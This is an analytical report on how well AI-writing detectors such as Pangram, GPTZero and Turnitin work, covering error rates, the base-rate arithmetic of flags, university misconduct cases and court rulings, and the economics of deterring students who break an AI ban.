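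A badly set threshold probably explains part of this. Park and colleagues used each tool as its developers had published it, and log-likelihood, one of the four simple methods, flagged 99.8% of their manuscripts. Saha and colleagues used the same method on peer reviews, but first adjusted its threshold until it flagged no reviews in a separate human-written set. In the test, it flagged no human reviews but caught fewer than half of the reviews written by newer models. Binoculars, which looked good on the manuscripts, caught only about a fifth of the newer models' reviews. A low false positive rate therefore means little without the share of AI text that the tool catches.

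### Text that a model has polished

Many rules allow writers to use an AI model for grammar and flow. Two 2026 studies tested Pangram and GPTZero on text edited this way, and their results differed widely.

Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of their 642 abstracts. They treat the rewrites as a stand-in for permitted AI assistance because the claims and findings were still the original author's. Saha and colleagues built a set of 50,156 peer reviews. Some were written entirely by people, some by a model given only the paper and the reviewing guidelines, and some by people and then polished by a model. Saha and colleagues' figures in the table are for five models, including GPT-5, with a variety of prompts.

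| | Karr and colleagues | Saha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Published abstracts | Peer reviews, about 350 words |
| The model's task | Make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" | Improve grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content |
| What counts as a flag | A score of 0.5 or more | The label "AI", but not "Mixed" |
| Polished text flagged by Pangram | 64% (2013–15), 80% (2023–25) | 3.1% |
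| Polished text flagged by GPTZero | 38% (2013–15), 49% (2023–25) | 3.4% |

The instructions account for some of the gap. Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite with at least some changes, which they admit is closer to light generative rewriting than to correcting grammar. Saha and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning and structure, and discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. When they also tried attaching the paper under review, leaving out the instruction to preserve content or setting a generous word limit, the models tended to add points the reviewer had not made. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI".

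How the two teams counted matters at least as much. Saha and colleagues treated "Mixed" as human, to give reviewers the benefit of the doubt. But Pangram labelled only 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", and GPTZero only 10.5%. Counting "Mixed" as a flag would therefore raise the share flagged from 3% to about 25% for Pangram and from 3% to about 90% for GPTZero. On that count, GPTZero did worse on the reviews than on the abstracts. Abstracts are also shorter and more formulaic than reviews, but neither study varied the type of text separately, so we can't tell how much this contributed.

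A student who asks a chatbot to make an essay sound better is closer to the conditions Karr and colleagues studied. Someone who only accepts corrections is much less likely to have their writing labelled "AI". Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion from Grammarly, a writing assistant, on 100 human-written reviews. Pangram labelled 89 of them "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Machine translation carried more risk. Pangram labelled at least 1% of reviews "AI" after they were translated into another language and back.

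Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot enforce rules that let reviewers use a model only for polishing. If organisers penalise only reviews labelled "AI", they falsely accuse about 3% of reviewers who used a model only to polish their own work. NeurIPS had more than 75,000 reviews in 2025, so this would mean about 2,250 false accusations if every review had been polished this way, though the real number would be lower. If organisers also penalise reviews labelled "Mixed", they falsely accuse a quarter or more of the reviewers who followed the rule in this way.

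Whether Pangram is accurate enough depends on how many false accusations a conference will accept. It labeled 3.1% of polished reviews "AI", compared with 92.6% of reviews that a model had expanded from a person's key points, so it separated the two groups fairly well. Saha and colleagues think 3% is far too high for an accusation of misconduct, which seems right if people would be punished on the label alone. They tested short texts that the detector scores in one piece, and they warn against using the rate as evidence for or against Pangram's accuracy on whole papers, such as those NeurIPS rejected.

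Attempts to build a better detector for reviews didn't solve the problem. The team trained a classifier on its own data, and it wrongly flagged 1.4% of polished reviews when its training data included text from the models that polished them. When the team left one model, Qwen-3, out of the training, the classifier wrongly flagged 11.5% of the reviews Qwen-3 had polished. Comparing each review with AI-written reviews of the same paper also had error rates of 4% or more.

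The difficulty also affects estimates of how common AI use is. Pangram's developers announced that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes many reviews with a substantial human contribution, because Pangram labels as "AI" over 90% of the reviews that a model has written up from a person's own points.

### AI text that detectors miss

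Pangram and GPTZero usually catch text that a model wrote entirely and nobody altered. They labelled about 96% or more of peer reviews "AI" when models had written them without any human opinion to work from. When Gemini wrote abstracts from the article, GPTZero missed about 15% of them and Pangram missed about 3%.

A comparison on news articles gave a similar result. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and Pangram labelled 108 of those as AI while GPTZero labelled them as human. The articles' true authorship was unknown, so Pangram may have flagged too many or GPTZero too few. Two of the co-authors, Emi and Spero, are from Pangram.

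A detector's catch rate can also fall suddenly when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno tested 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced human-written abstracts to key points, then wrote new abstracts from them. Pangram labeled 6.5% of the GPT-5 abstracts fully human, but 79.8% of those from Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model and the newest of the 23. This miss rate had no clear relation to a model's release date.

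To find out why, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors, with thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. Detectors trained on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites for 18 of 20 versions. The exceptions were GPT-5 (26.6%) and Muse-Glimmer (3.8%), whose vocabularies differed most from those of their companies' earlier models. Across all pairs of models, the more the vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one model did on the other's rewrites (a rank correlation of −0.85).

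Retraining helps, but each approach had a drawback. A single detector trained on all 23 models still missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer abstracts. Running 23 separate detectors together caught nearly all the AI text but falsely flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Detectors trained only on the latest OpenAI models caught almost nothing from GPT-4. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026. Its successor may handle Muse-Glimmer better, but the same problem may return with the next model that writes differently.

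AI text is harder to detect when someone has altered it on purpose. Both 2026 studies used Undetectable AI's humanizer, a tool sold to rewrite AI text so that detectors do not flag it. Karr and colleagues found that the share of Gemini's rewrites flagged by Pangram fell to between 1.5% and 3.4%, and the share flagged by GPTZero fell to about 4%. Saha and colleagues humanized reviews that models had written entirely. Pangram still labelled 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed", and GPTZero labelled 86.7% "AI".

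Different labels explained the disagreement about polishing, but they cannot explain this one. Pangram's average score on the humanized abstracts from 2023 to 2025 was about 0.03 out of 1, so few of them came close to being flagged. The type of text, the humanizer's settings or version, and the underlying models may all contribute to the disagreement. Saha and colleagues humanized text from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which are older than the Gemini model in the other study. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their original meaning, so some may have misstated the papers' findings and been of little use to a writer.

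The humanizer that let nearly all the AI abstracts through could also make an honest reviewer look guilty to one of the two detectors. Saha and colleagues put polished human reviews through it, imagining a cautious reviewer who wants to avoid a false accusation. The share of these reviews that GPTZero labeled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6%, while Pangram's share hardly changed.

### Differences between writers and fields

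Newer commercial detectors do not seem to show the bias against non-native English speakers that Liang's team found in 2023. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate among international applicants, or among those who had taken TOEFL or a similar test. However, they studied applicants to only one graduate programme, who may write better English than the average international student. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also cites later work in which carefully built detectors were not biased against non-native speakers, though it warns that some detectors may still be biased against certain groups.

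Park and colleagues add evidence that style can affect a detector even when the author and content stay the same. They compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with versions corrected by native-speaking editors. On the older manuscripts, editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector, from 25.2% to 31.6%, but lowered that of MAGE, another free detector, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Scores generally changed more when the editing was heavier. They didn't test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin and had no manuscripts by native speakers, so the study can't show whether any of those products is unfair to non-native writers. Mount Royal predicts that detectors will also wrongly flag neurodivergent students' work and technical writing more often, but gives no measurements for either.

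Differences between academic fields are large, and harder to interpret. Karr and colleagues left the abstracts from 2023 to 2025 as published. Pangram flagged 2.1% of these in chemistry, 9.6% in computer science, 24.1% in political science and 26.6% in theology. GPTZero's figures were lower, but it also flagged far more in political science and theology. Scores tended to be higher for text with long words and academic vocabulary, so the team suggested that the detectors react to the style of these fields.

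Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015 in any of the four fields. If Pangram misclassified ordinary theological prose as AI-written, it should have flagged some of the older abstracts too. More likely, authors in political science and theology were using AI more by 2023, or writing in those fields had changed. Karr and colleagues say the flags on recent abstracts are not confirmed false positives.

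Miss rates also vary by field. Nakajima and Mizuno found that Pangram missed 45.2% of AI rewrites in the health sciences but 26.5% in the social sciences. A journal that screened every submission with the same settings would therefore catch AI text more often in some fields than in others.

### Turnitin and what "unreliable" means now

Karr and colleagues list the vendors' claimed false positive rates, including 0.08% for GPTZero and near zero for Pangram, and call them inconsistent with the 9% to 15% of recent abstracts that the two tools flagged. That comparison is unfair because the vendors' claims are about text written without any AI, and the team's own result on the older abstracts supports those claims. Pangram and GPTZero do not regularly flag people who wrote without AI, but it is fair to call them unreliable in that a flag does not show what the AI did and a text without a flag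 may still be AI-written.

Universities have mostly licensed Turnitin's detector, and there is much less independent evidence about it. Turnitin refused to let journalists test it, according to Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?*. The company claims a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents and has given 4% for single sentences. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* defines a false positive as fully human-written text that the tool identifies as AI, so the claimed rates don't cover essays that students wrote themselves and then polished with a model.

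A recent test gives the company some support. Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company, ran 81 essays through Turnitin, some written by humans, some by chatbots and some by both. The detector flagged none of the purely human essays, and every passage it flagged was from a chatbot, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). But it consistently misjudged how much of an essay AI had written. Its score was often too high when the AI share was 15% to 40%, and too low when the share was 70% to 100%. Do mentions another study in which a detector cleared all 160 genuine student assignments, but Waterloo's staff found human texts that Turnitin scored at 100%.

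Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, replied that the scores in Atamhenwan's test moved in the right direction, and that a small set of artificial mixtures might not reflect real submissions. He said Turnitin deliberately misses some AI text to reduce unfounded accusations. Since July 2024, Turnitin has shown an asterisk instead of a number for scores from 1% to 19%, where it says false positives are more common.

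"Poorly tested" describes Turnitin more accurately than "unreliable". The available tests suggest that it rarely flags purely human essays, though the samples are far too small to confirm the company's figure. They also suggest that universities should not read Turnitin's percentage as the share of an essay that AI wrote. In the best independent measurement so far, Perkins and colleagues found in 2024 that Turnitin caught 7.9% of altered AI text, though it may have improved since.

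## What does a flag prove, and what happens to the person flagged?

A lecturer with a flagged essay needs to know how likely the essay is to break the rule. That chance depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all essays in the class that break the rule. The same detector's flags can therefore be nearly always right in one class and wrong half the time in another.

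### From error rates to the chance that a flag is right

Suppose a rule bans AI altogether. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true positive rate (the share of AI-written papers that the detector flags) and *f* the false positive rate on human-written papers. Out of *N* papers, *bN* are AI-written, and the detector flags *t* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are human-written, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule:

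chance that a flag is right = (*t* × *b*) / (*t* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Bassett and colleagues keep *t* at 90% and *f* at 1% for their 1,000 papers and vary only the number that AI wrote.

| AI-written papers | Correct flags | False positives | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 300 | 270 | 7 | 97.5% |

About half of the flags are wrong when 10 of the papers are AI-written, compared with one in forty when 300 are. Bassett and colleagues think staff commonly read a 1% false positive rate as a 99% chance that a flagged paper is AI-written, which is wrong in both cases.

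The calculation is easier to reuse when written as odds. If 10 papers in 1,000 are AI-written, the odds that any one of them is AI-written are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by *t*/*f*, so this ratio measures the flag's strength as evidence. Here *t*/*f* is 90, which makes the odds 90 to 99, a probability of 47.6%.

Because *f* is on the bottom of that ratio, small reductions in it make a flag much more reliable. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays in any year. With *f* at 0.1% and *t* still at 90%, a flag would be right 90% of the time even if only 10 of the 1,000 papers were AI-written.

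A flag is more likely to be wrong when students disguise AI-written text. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 papers are AI-written, and the students rework all of them before submitting. If the detector catches only 7.9% of them, as Turnitin's did with altered text in 2024, and has a 1% false positive rate, it would make about 8 correct flags and 9 false ones. An honest student would be no more likely to be flagged than before, but just over half of the flags would be wrong.

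### When the rule allows polishing

This example uses an invented mix of 1,000 essays under a rule that allows AI polishing, so a flag on a polished essay is a false positive. Students wrote 600 of the essays unaided, and wrote another 250 themselves but had a model polish them. Of the 150 that break the rule, 50 are plain AI text and 100 are AI text that students put through a humanizer. The flag rates are Pangram's, measured on research abstracts and peer reviews, not student essays. The first column of flags uses Karr and colleagues' rates for abstracts: 0% for unaided text, 80.1% for polished text, 97.3% for plain AI text and 3.4% for humanized text. The second column replaces the 80.1% with the 3.1% that Saha and colleagues found for polished peer reviews.

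| Essays | Number | Allowed? | Flags, polished text at 80.1% | Flags, polished text at 3.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 600 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Polished | 250 | Yes | 200 | 8 |
| Plain AI text | 50 | No | 49 | 49 |
| Humanized AI text | 100 | No | 3 | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | | 252 | 60 |
| Share of flags on students who kept the rule | | | 79% | 13% |

The 79% and 13% figures differ only because the two studies used different methods to polish texts and count flags. If a university permits polishing, students will do both light and heavy editing, and the university can't tell from a flag which kind a student did.

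The wording of the rule matters as much as the detector. If this university had banned AI altogether, all 252 flags in the first column would have been correct, because Pangram flagged none of the unaided essays. But the university allows polishing, so 200 of those flags are false accusations.

In both columns, about 98 of the 150 students who broke the rule get no flag, and nearly all of them used a humanizer. Staff could catch more of them by also acting on Pangram's "Mixed" label. In Saha and colleagues' tests, Pangram labelled 93% of humanized reviews and about 25% of polished ones either "AI" or "Mixed". At those rates it would flag 93 of the humanized essays, along with 63 that students had only polished. About 31% of all flags would go to students who kept the rule.

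### Can a flag meet the standard of proof?

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, meaning a claim must be more likely true than not. Bassett and colleagues argue that detector results can't meet this standard. They also list things that staff use to back up a flag: typical AI phrases, a change from the student's earlier style, resemblance to a chatbot's answer to the same question, silence, missing drafts, and a confession under pressure. They write that no combination of these will ever reach "more likely than not".

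Their own example seems to conflict with that. In the classes with 100 and 300 AI-written papers, a flag alone makes it more than 90% likely that AI wrote the paper. They reply that nobody knows the base rate in a real class, so nobody can say which row of the table applies. But a panel doesn't need the exact figure. With this detector, a flagged paper is more likely than not to be AI-written once the base rate exceeds *f*/(*t* + *f*), which is 1.1%. There are probably few unsupervised essay assignments left where a lecturer would confidently put the base rate below that.

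We can limit the share of flags that are wrong even without a base rate. A detector with a false positive rate of *f* wrongly flags at most *f* times the number of papers, so the share of its flags that are wrong is at most *f* divided by the share of papers it flags. Isley and colleagues studied a public policy programme that banned AI outright, where 56% of applicants in 2025 had at least one flagged essay. On essays from before ChatGPT, the worse of the two detectors wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants. If its error rate was no higher in 2025, at most about one in 70 flagged applicants was innocent.

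Bassett and colleagues would dispute that last condition. People pick up turns of phrase from what they read, and they now read a lot of AI text, so students' unaided writing may differ from that of students before 2022. Tests on old essays can't show whether this has happened, but universities could find out by running a detector on essays that students write today in an invigilated room.

It is also uncomfortable to hold a high base rate against one person. If 60% of a class used AI, a student picked at random is more likely than not to have broken the rule, before anyone has read the essay. No panel should convict on that, and I doubt any would. A flag is better evidence because it concerns the student's own text, but its weight still depends partly on how many classmates used AI, so panels have good reason to want more evidence.

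Additional evidence strengthens a flag only if it is independent of what the detector measured. A lecturer who runs a flagged essay through a second detector, or looks for stock AI phrases in it, is mostly examining the features that set off the first detector. Bassett and colleagues compare agreement between detectors to a consensus among phrenologists. The comparison is unfair to the better tools, but they are right that detectors can agree because they share the same errors.

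Flags on several essays by one student probably aren't independent evidence, because a student whose natural style sets off the detector once may well set it off again. If the detector's mistakes were independent, two flags would multiply the odds of AI use by 90 × 90 = 8,100, and even with a base rate of 1% the student would be 98.8% likely to have used AI. *AI and academic misconduct*, from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for student complaints in England and Wales, describes a student whose essays may have been flagged repeatedly in this way. The student, who has autism, said that the detector had already flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own. A panel gave the second essay zero. After the OIA upheld the student's complaint, the university looked again and found no misconduct.

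Drafts and oral questioning are more useful because they don't depend on the wording of the final text. Notes and versions that show an argument slowly changing make it less likely that a chatbot wrote the essay in one go, although AI agents can now fake such a history. Missing drafts prove little, since plenty of honest students don't keep them. Bassett and colleagues call it "strong evidence" when a student can't speak to their own work. They want staff to ask such questions as part of the assessment, because they think a student under formal investigation has a right to silence. Evidence from questioning isn't on their list, so even on their view, a flag that leads a lecturer to talk to the student can end in a case that meets the standard.

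Their "never" is therefore too strong, at least where a rule bans all AI and the detector rarely errs. It is much closer to the truth where the rule allows polishing. In the first column of the polishing example, a flag raises the chance that a student broke the rule from 15% to only 21%. Finding many typical AI phrases in the essay is almost no further evidence, because polishing would add them too.

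### Washington State University

Bill Davis, a vice provost at Washington State University, wrote a memo in February 2026 about dropping Turnitin's AI detector. According to the memo, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026), Turnitin checked 148,547 assessments there in the autumn term of 2024. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, Davis wrote, almost 1,485 of them were probably flagged by mistake.

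Like Vanderbilt's, that estimate wrongly applies the 1% rate to AI-written work too. If AI wrote a fifth of the assessments, there would be about 1,190 false flags, and if it wrote half, about 740. The estimate of 1,485 is right only if no student used AI that term, so it is the highest number possible at a 1% rate. The real number could be higher if Turnitin's error rate is above 1%. Davis gives the company's claim as 1–2% and mentions studies with higher figures.

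Most flags never become a case, and the memo doesn't include the number that did. Of the AI cases that the university's hearing boards took up between 2023 and 2025, 33% ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector result with no supporting evidence. That figure isn't a false positive rate, because the boards cleared these students for lack of evidence, and some of them may well have used AI.

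The figure is more informative about the instructors. The university had forbidden them to rely on a detector alone, but they did so in a third of the cases. The rule protected those students from a finding of misconduct, but not from an accusation and a hearing. The instructors may not have known the rule, or they may have had no other evidence to submit, which is common when marking take-home essays.

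WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* collects some faculty members' objections to the cancellation. They complained that Davis had justified it largely by citing a use of the detector that was already against the rules. Some had treated a flag as a reason to investigate further, for instance by comparing the essay with the student's earlier work. The objectors also asked what data supported the claim that false accusations were causing students growing distress and anger, and what teachers of online, writing-heavy courses were supposed to do now.

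Removing the detector does not necessarily mean fewer false accusations, because teachers will still have suspicions, and Davis points out that even expert readers wrongly suspect human writing at least 4% of the time. According to the memo, suspicion alone isn't enough for a finding, whether it comes from software or a person. Apart from accuracy, the memo mentions that instructors could see Turnitin's report but students couldn't, so a student had no chance to explain a flag before the instructor acted on it.

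### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) had much the same rule as Washington State. When the university still used Turnitin's detector, its guidance *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff to treat a flag as a first sign and to send additional evidence with any case they referred for investigation.

Internal documents obtained by Australia's national broadcaster suggest that this often didn't happen. Bergin (2025) reported in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that the university registered nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, and regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had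 immediately dismissed any that rested on the detector alone.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a student can face an accusation for weeks or months before the university drops the case for lack of evidence. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this contributed to her missing out on one. A paramedic student whose essay Turnitin had scored at 84% asked for the rest of the evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting.

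Officially, ACU had to prove misconduct, but its integrity officers emailed students asking for handwritten notes and internet search histories to rule out AI use. The paramedic student said that the officers had no search warrant, but that a student who may have to repeat a unit does as they ask. Broadley said the university had since stopped making these requests. ACU dropped the detector in March 2025, after knowing about problems with it for more than a year, according to the documents Bergin describes.

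The number of students accused seems to depend heavily on the institution. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists only 14 cases for the academic year 2024–25, and the college found 12 of them proven. One ended in expulsion, and in three others the student lost the marks for a whole year. The low number of accusations and high rate of proof suggest that Imperial pursues only strong cases, though it might also miss a great deal of misconduct.

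### Ombudsmen and courts

When students challenge a finding, the outside body usually examines how the university reached it. OIA's *Casework note* requires the university to prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities, and the university can't make the student disprove it. Decision-makers should understand what detection software can and can't do, weigh its results against other evidence, and share the report with the student. If they hold a viva (an oral examination of the submitted work), they should allow for the time that has passed.

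Universities lost several of the published cases because they had skipped some of this. One held a viva after a Turnitin flag, decided that an international student didn't understand the work well enough, and gave it a zero. The OIA upheld the complaint because the student hadn't seen the evidence beforehand and because the viva had covered the subject but not how the student had gone about the assignment. In another case, a panel recorded that a student had admitted to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The transcript showed only that the student had looked up synonyms on Google. The OIA also criticised the university for not asking for drafts, and for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. (The student still lost on a separate charge of collusion.)

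Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, sees cases like these as the predictable result of using unreliable tools on students who write in a second language. A handful of summaries can't show that, because the OIA had received few complaints about AI and students with light penalties may not bother to complain. The university also clearly won one of the cases, since the student had told the examiners in a viva about using AI and had not declared it on the form provided. The cases are better evidence that panels handle flags badly than that the flags are wrong.

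An American judge took a similar approach in January 2026. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York State, had written a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, the professor reported it, and the university ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued in court that Turnitin is reliable and that the professor had also relied on judgement from ten years of teaching.

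Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. After the university's decision, the professor had emailed Newby, surprised that the integrity office hadn't reached its own conclusion, and encouraged an appeal. The judge thought this undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser and let the officer who issued the finding decide the appeal. That officer had ignored the results Newby's parents got from two other detectors, which rated the essay as human-written.

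Newby did not have to prove who wrote the essay. New York courts ask only whether a private university acted without a rational basis or broke its own rules, so the court did not decide whether Turnitin was right. It did treat the parents' detector results as evidence that the university should have considered. That is reasonable, but the results may have been weak evidence. If a detector catches 40% of AI text, as seven tools did on average in a 2024 test, a clean result lowers the odds of AI use by only about 40%.

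Going to court can also make the accusation public. A University of Michigan student is suing after the university put her on probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She argues that staff mistook writing traits linked to her disabilities for AI. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reported that the judge had refused to let her sue anonymously. The court has not yet ruled on the accusation, which she now has to contest under her own name. An internal appeal is less public and sometimes works. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, describes a student in Houston who got an F for alleged AI use and had it overturned.

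### Beyond reasonable doubt

Dutch universities must meet a higher standard of proof. The Council of State, the country's highest court for education disputes, requires them to show beyond reasonable doubt that a student committed fraud. If that means 95% certainty, which is only a convention, a flag from the detector in Bassett and colleagues' example would not be enough on its own unless more than 17% of the papers were AI-written. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* summarises three AI cases the court decided in summer 2026. The fourth case in the table went to an appeals board at Maastricht University in March.

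| Student | Evidence of AI use | Student's explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen, marketing thesis | Invented sources in the bibliography | ChatGPT garbled the list while reorganising it | Cleared |
| Rotterdam, media and business | Invented sources; missing or incomplete AI declarations | Short of time, had AI compile the bibliographies | Fraud |
| Maastricht, literature reviews | Wrong years, titles and page numbers | Worked from memory and incomplete notes; dyslexia | Fraud |
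| Maastricht, constitutional law | 100% Turnitin score; poor answers about the work | Interview came a month later; stress | Fraud |

In the first three cases, the evidence was faulty references, which a judge can check, unlike a detector score. In the Groningen case, the university claimed that three sources cited in the main text were also AI inventions, but Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026) reported that the judge found all three "after a simple search". The court concluded that the student had made a mistake that deserved a lower mark but had not committed fraud. Bassett and colleagues, by contrast, think that submitting invented references is misconduct however they came about, which makes the question of AI irrelevant.

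Drafts mattered in that case, because the student could show the court an earlier bibliography without invented sources. The university's appeals board had drawn the opposite conclusion in what appears to be the same case. According to University of Groningen's *CBE Z26002057 Fraude*, it found faulty sources in a version from two weeks before the final one, so it didn't believe that the errors were introduced at the last moment. In the case of the literature reviews, the student handed over her old notes to explain the errors, and lost partly because the judge couldn't find the errors in the notes.

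Of the four cases, only the constitutional law case began with a detector, so it tests the claim that a flag can't be part of adequate proof. In Maastricht University's *Zaaknummer 2025.487* (2026), the board held that a Turnitin report can't be decisive by itself, even at 100%. But tutors had also questioned the student about her paper, and they reported that she couldn't explain its key concepts or reproduce the main steps of its argument, and that her spoken English was far below the standard of the text. The student replied that she had been stressed, and that people have time to find the right words when they write. The board accepted that she might have forgotten exact phrases after a month, but not the central ideas, and found fraud proved beyond reasonable doubt. She lost her marks for the whole course and couldn't take the resit.

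That decision relies mostly on the questioning, a kind of evidence that Bassett and colleagues consider strong. The other evidence is weaker. Many people write a second language better than they speak it, and the examiners' complaint that the paper's structure was mechanical and generic could apply to many honest first drafts. The board also described Turnitin's 100% as the probability that the student had used AI. As ACU explained to its own staff, the percentage is the share of the text that the tool attributes to AI, so a score of 100% doesn't mean certainty.

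Invented references have decided cases elsewhere too. Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, reported that a Dubai court had upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis that contained invented references. Such references are about the best evidence a panel can get from a finished text, because anyone can look up a source and the student can answer by producing it. But a panel can only catch students this way if they didn't check their references.

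## Do people obey an AI ban that is hard to check?

A student who checks and reworks a chatbot's text is much harder to catch than one who doesn't. Whether such students obey a ban depends partly on whether they expect to benefit from breaking it. Economists have studied this kind of choice since Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, which describes an offender who weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment and how likely it is.

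### When does breaking the ban pay?

Let *b* be what a student gains by breaking an AI ban, measured in hours of work saved. Let *F* be the penalty in the same unit, such as the hours it takes to repeat part of a course. Detectors and panels make mistakes, so honest students run some risk too. Call the chance of a penalty *q*₁ for a student who broke the ban and *q*₀ for one who didn't. On average, breaking the ban is worth *b* − *q*₁*F* and obeying it is worth −*q*₀*F*, so obeying is the better choice only if

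*b* < (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *F*

Becker was mainly concerned with punishing the guilty. Ivan Png's 1986 paper *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* worked out the effect of punishing the innocent, which Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell include in their 2007 survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. Missing guilty people and punishing innocent ones both narrow the gap in expected punishment between breaking a rule and obeying it. A one-percentage-point increase in either error rate weakens deterrence by the same amount.

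Suppose a chatbot would save a student ten hours. The table gives the smallest penalty that would make obeying the ban worthwhile if every flag led to a penalty. That assumption exaggerates the risk for everyone. The 90% and 1% in the first row come from Bassett and colleagues' example, and 7.9% is the share of altered AI text that Turnitin caught in the 2024 test.

| Chance of a penalty if guilty | Chance if innocent | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost of that penalty to an innocent student |
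|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 11 hours | 0.1 hours |
| 50% | 1% | 20 hours | 0.2 hours |
| 7.9% | 0% | 127 hours | 0 hours |
| 7.9% | 1% | 145 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 7.9% | 5% | 345 hours | 17 hours |

A university can make up for a weak detector with a harsher penalty, but this also raises innocent students' average loss, *q*₀*F*. At the smallest penalty that deters, that loss equals *b* divided by (*q*₁/*q*₀ − 1). If every flag leads to a penalty, *q*₁/*q*₀ also measures how strong a flag is as evidence, so the weaker the evidence, the more innocent students lose under a penalty that deters. In the last row, guilty students are less than twice as likely as innocent ones to be penalized, so an innocent student loses more on average from wrongful penalties than from giving up the chatbot.

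Penalties are also limited in how harsh they can be. The most a university can do is expel a student, and a panel considering expulsion may ask for stronger proof, which lowers *q*₁.

Under a rule that allows polishing, *q*₁ − *q*₀ can even be negative. In Karr and colleagues' tests, Pangram flagged most polished abstracts but hardly any humanized ones. If a university punished every flag, a student who polished an essay within the rules could run a far greater risk than one who cheated and hid it. Raising the penalty would make this worse. An honest student's safest response is to stop using the help the rule allows. Png's article covers the same kind of effect, in which the risk of wrongful liability deters people from a lawful activity.

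In his 2013 review of research on crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. This conflicts with the formula, in which a small chance of a severe penalty deters as well as a large chance of a mild one, as long as no innocent people are punished. If students behave similarly, a university that expels one student a year deters the rest less than one that reliably makes offenders redo the work. Nagin's evidence comes from policing and prisons, so applying it to students is an analogy, but it suggests that a harsh penalty is a poor substitute for detection.

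Many people also obey rules when they have no reason to fear punishment. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed residents of Chicago and found that their belief in the legitimacy of the authorities predicted obedience better than their fear of getting caught. That belief depended heavily on whether they thought the authorities treated people fairly. If the formula includes the guilt a student would feel about breaking the rule, *g*, the student obeys if *b* < *g* + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*F*. A student with a large enough *g* obeys even if the detector is useless. Wrongful accusations could then weaken obedience in two ways, by raising *q*₀ and by making other students feel less obliged to follow the rule.

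### How many students break a rule?

Surveys measure how many students use AI much more often than they measure how many break a rule by using it. The 94% figure for British students comes from *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), a survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. A polling company questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates for it in December 2025, and Kortext, which sells AI study tools, sponsored it. The share using AI for assessed work was just over half two years earlier. The survey also asked students which uses they consider acceptable.

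| Use of AI in assessed work | Have done it | Consider it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Summarising an article | 49% | 50% |
| Structuring one's thoughts | 39% | 43% |
| Generating text and editing it before including it | 25% | 23% |
| Including AI text directly | 12% | 15% |

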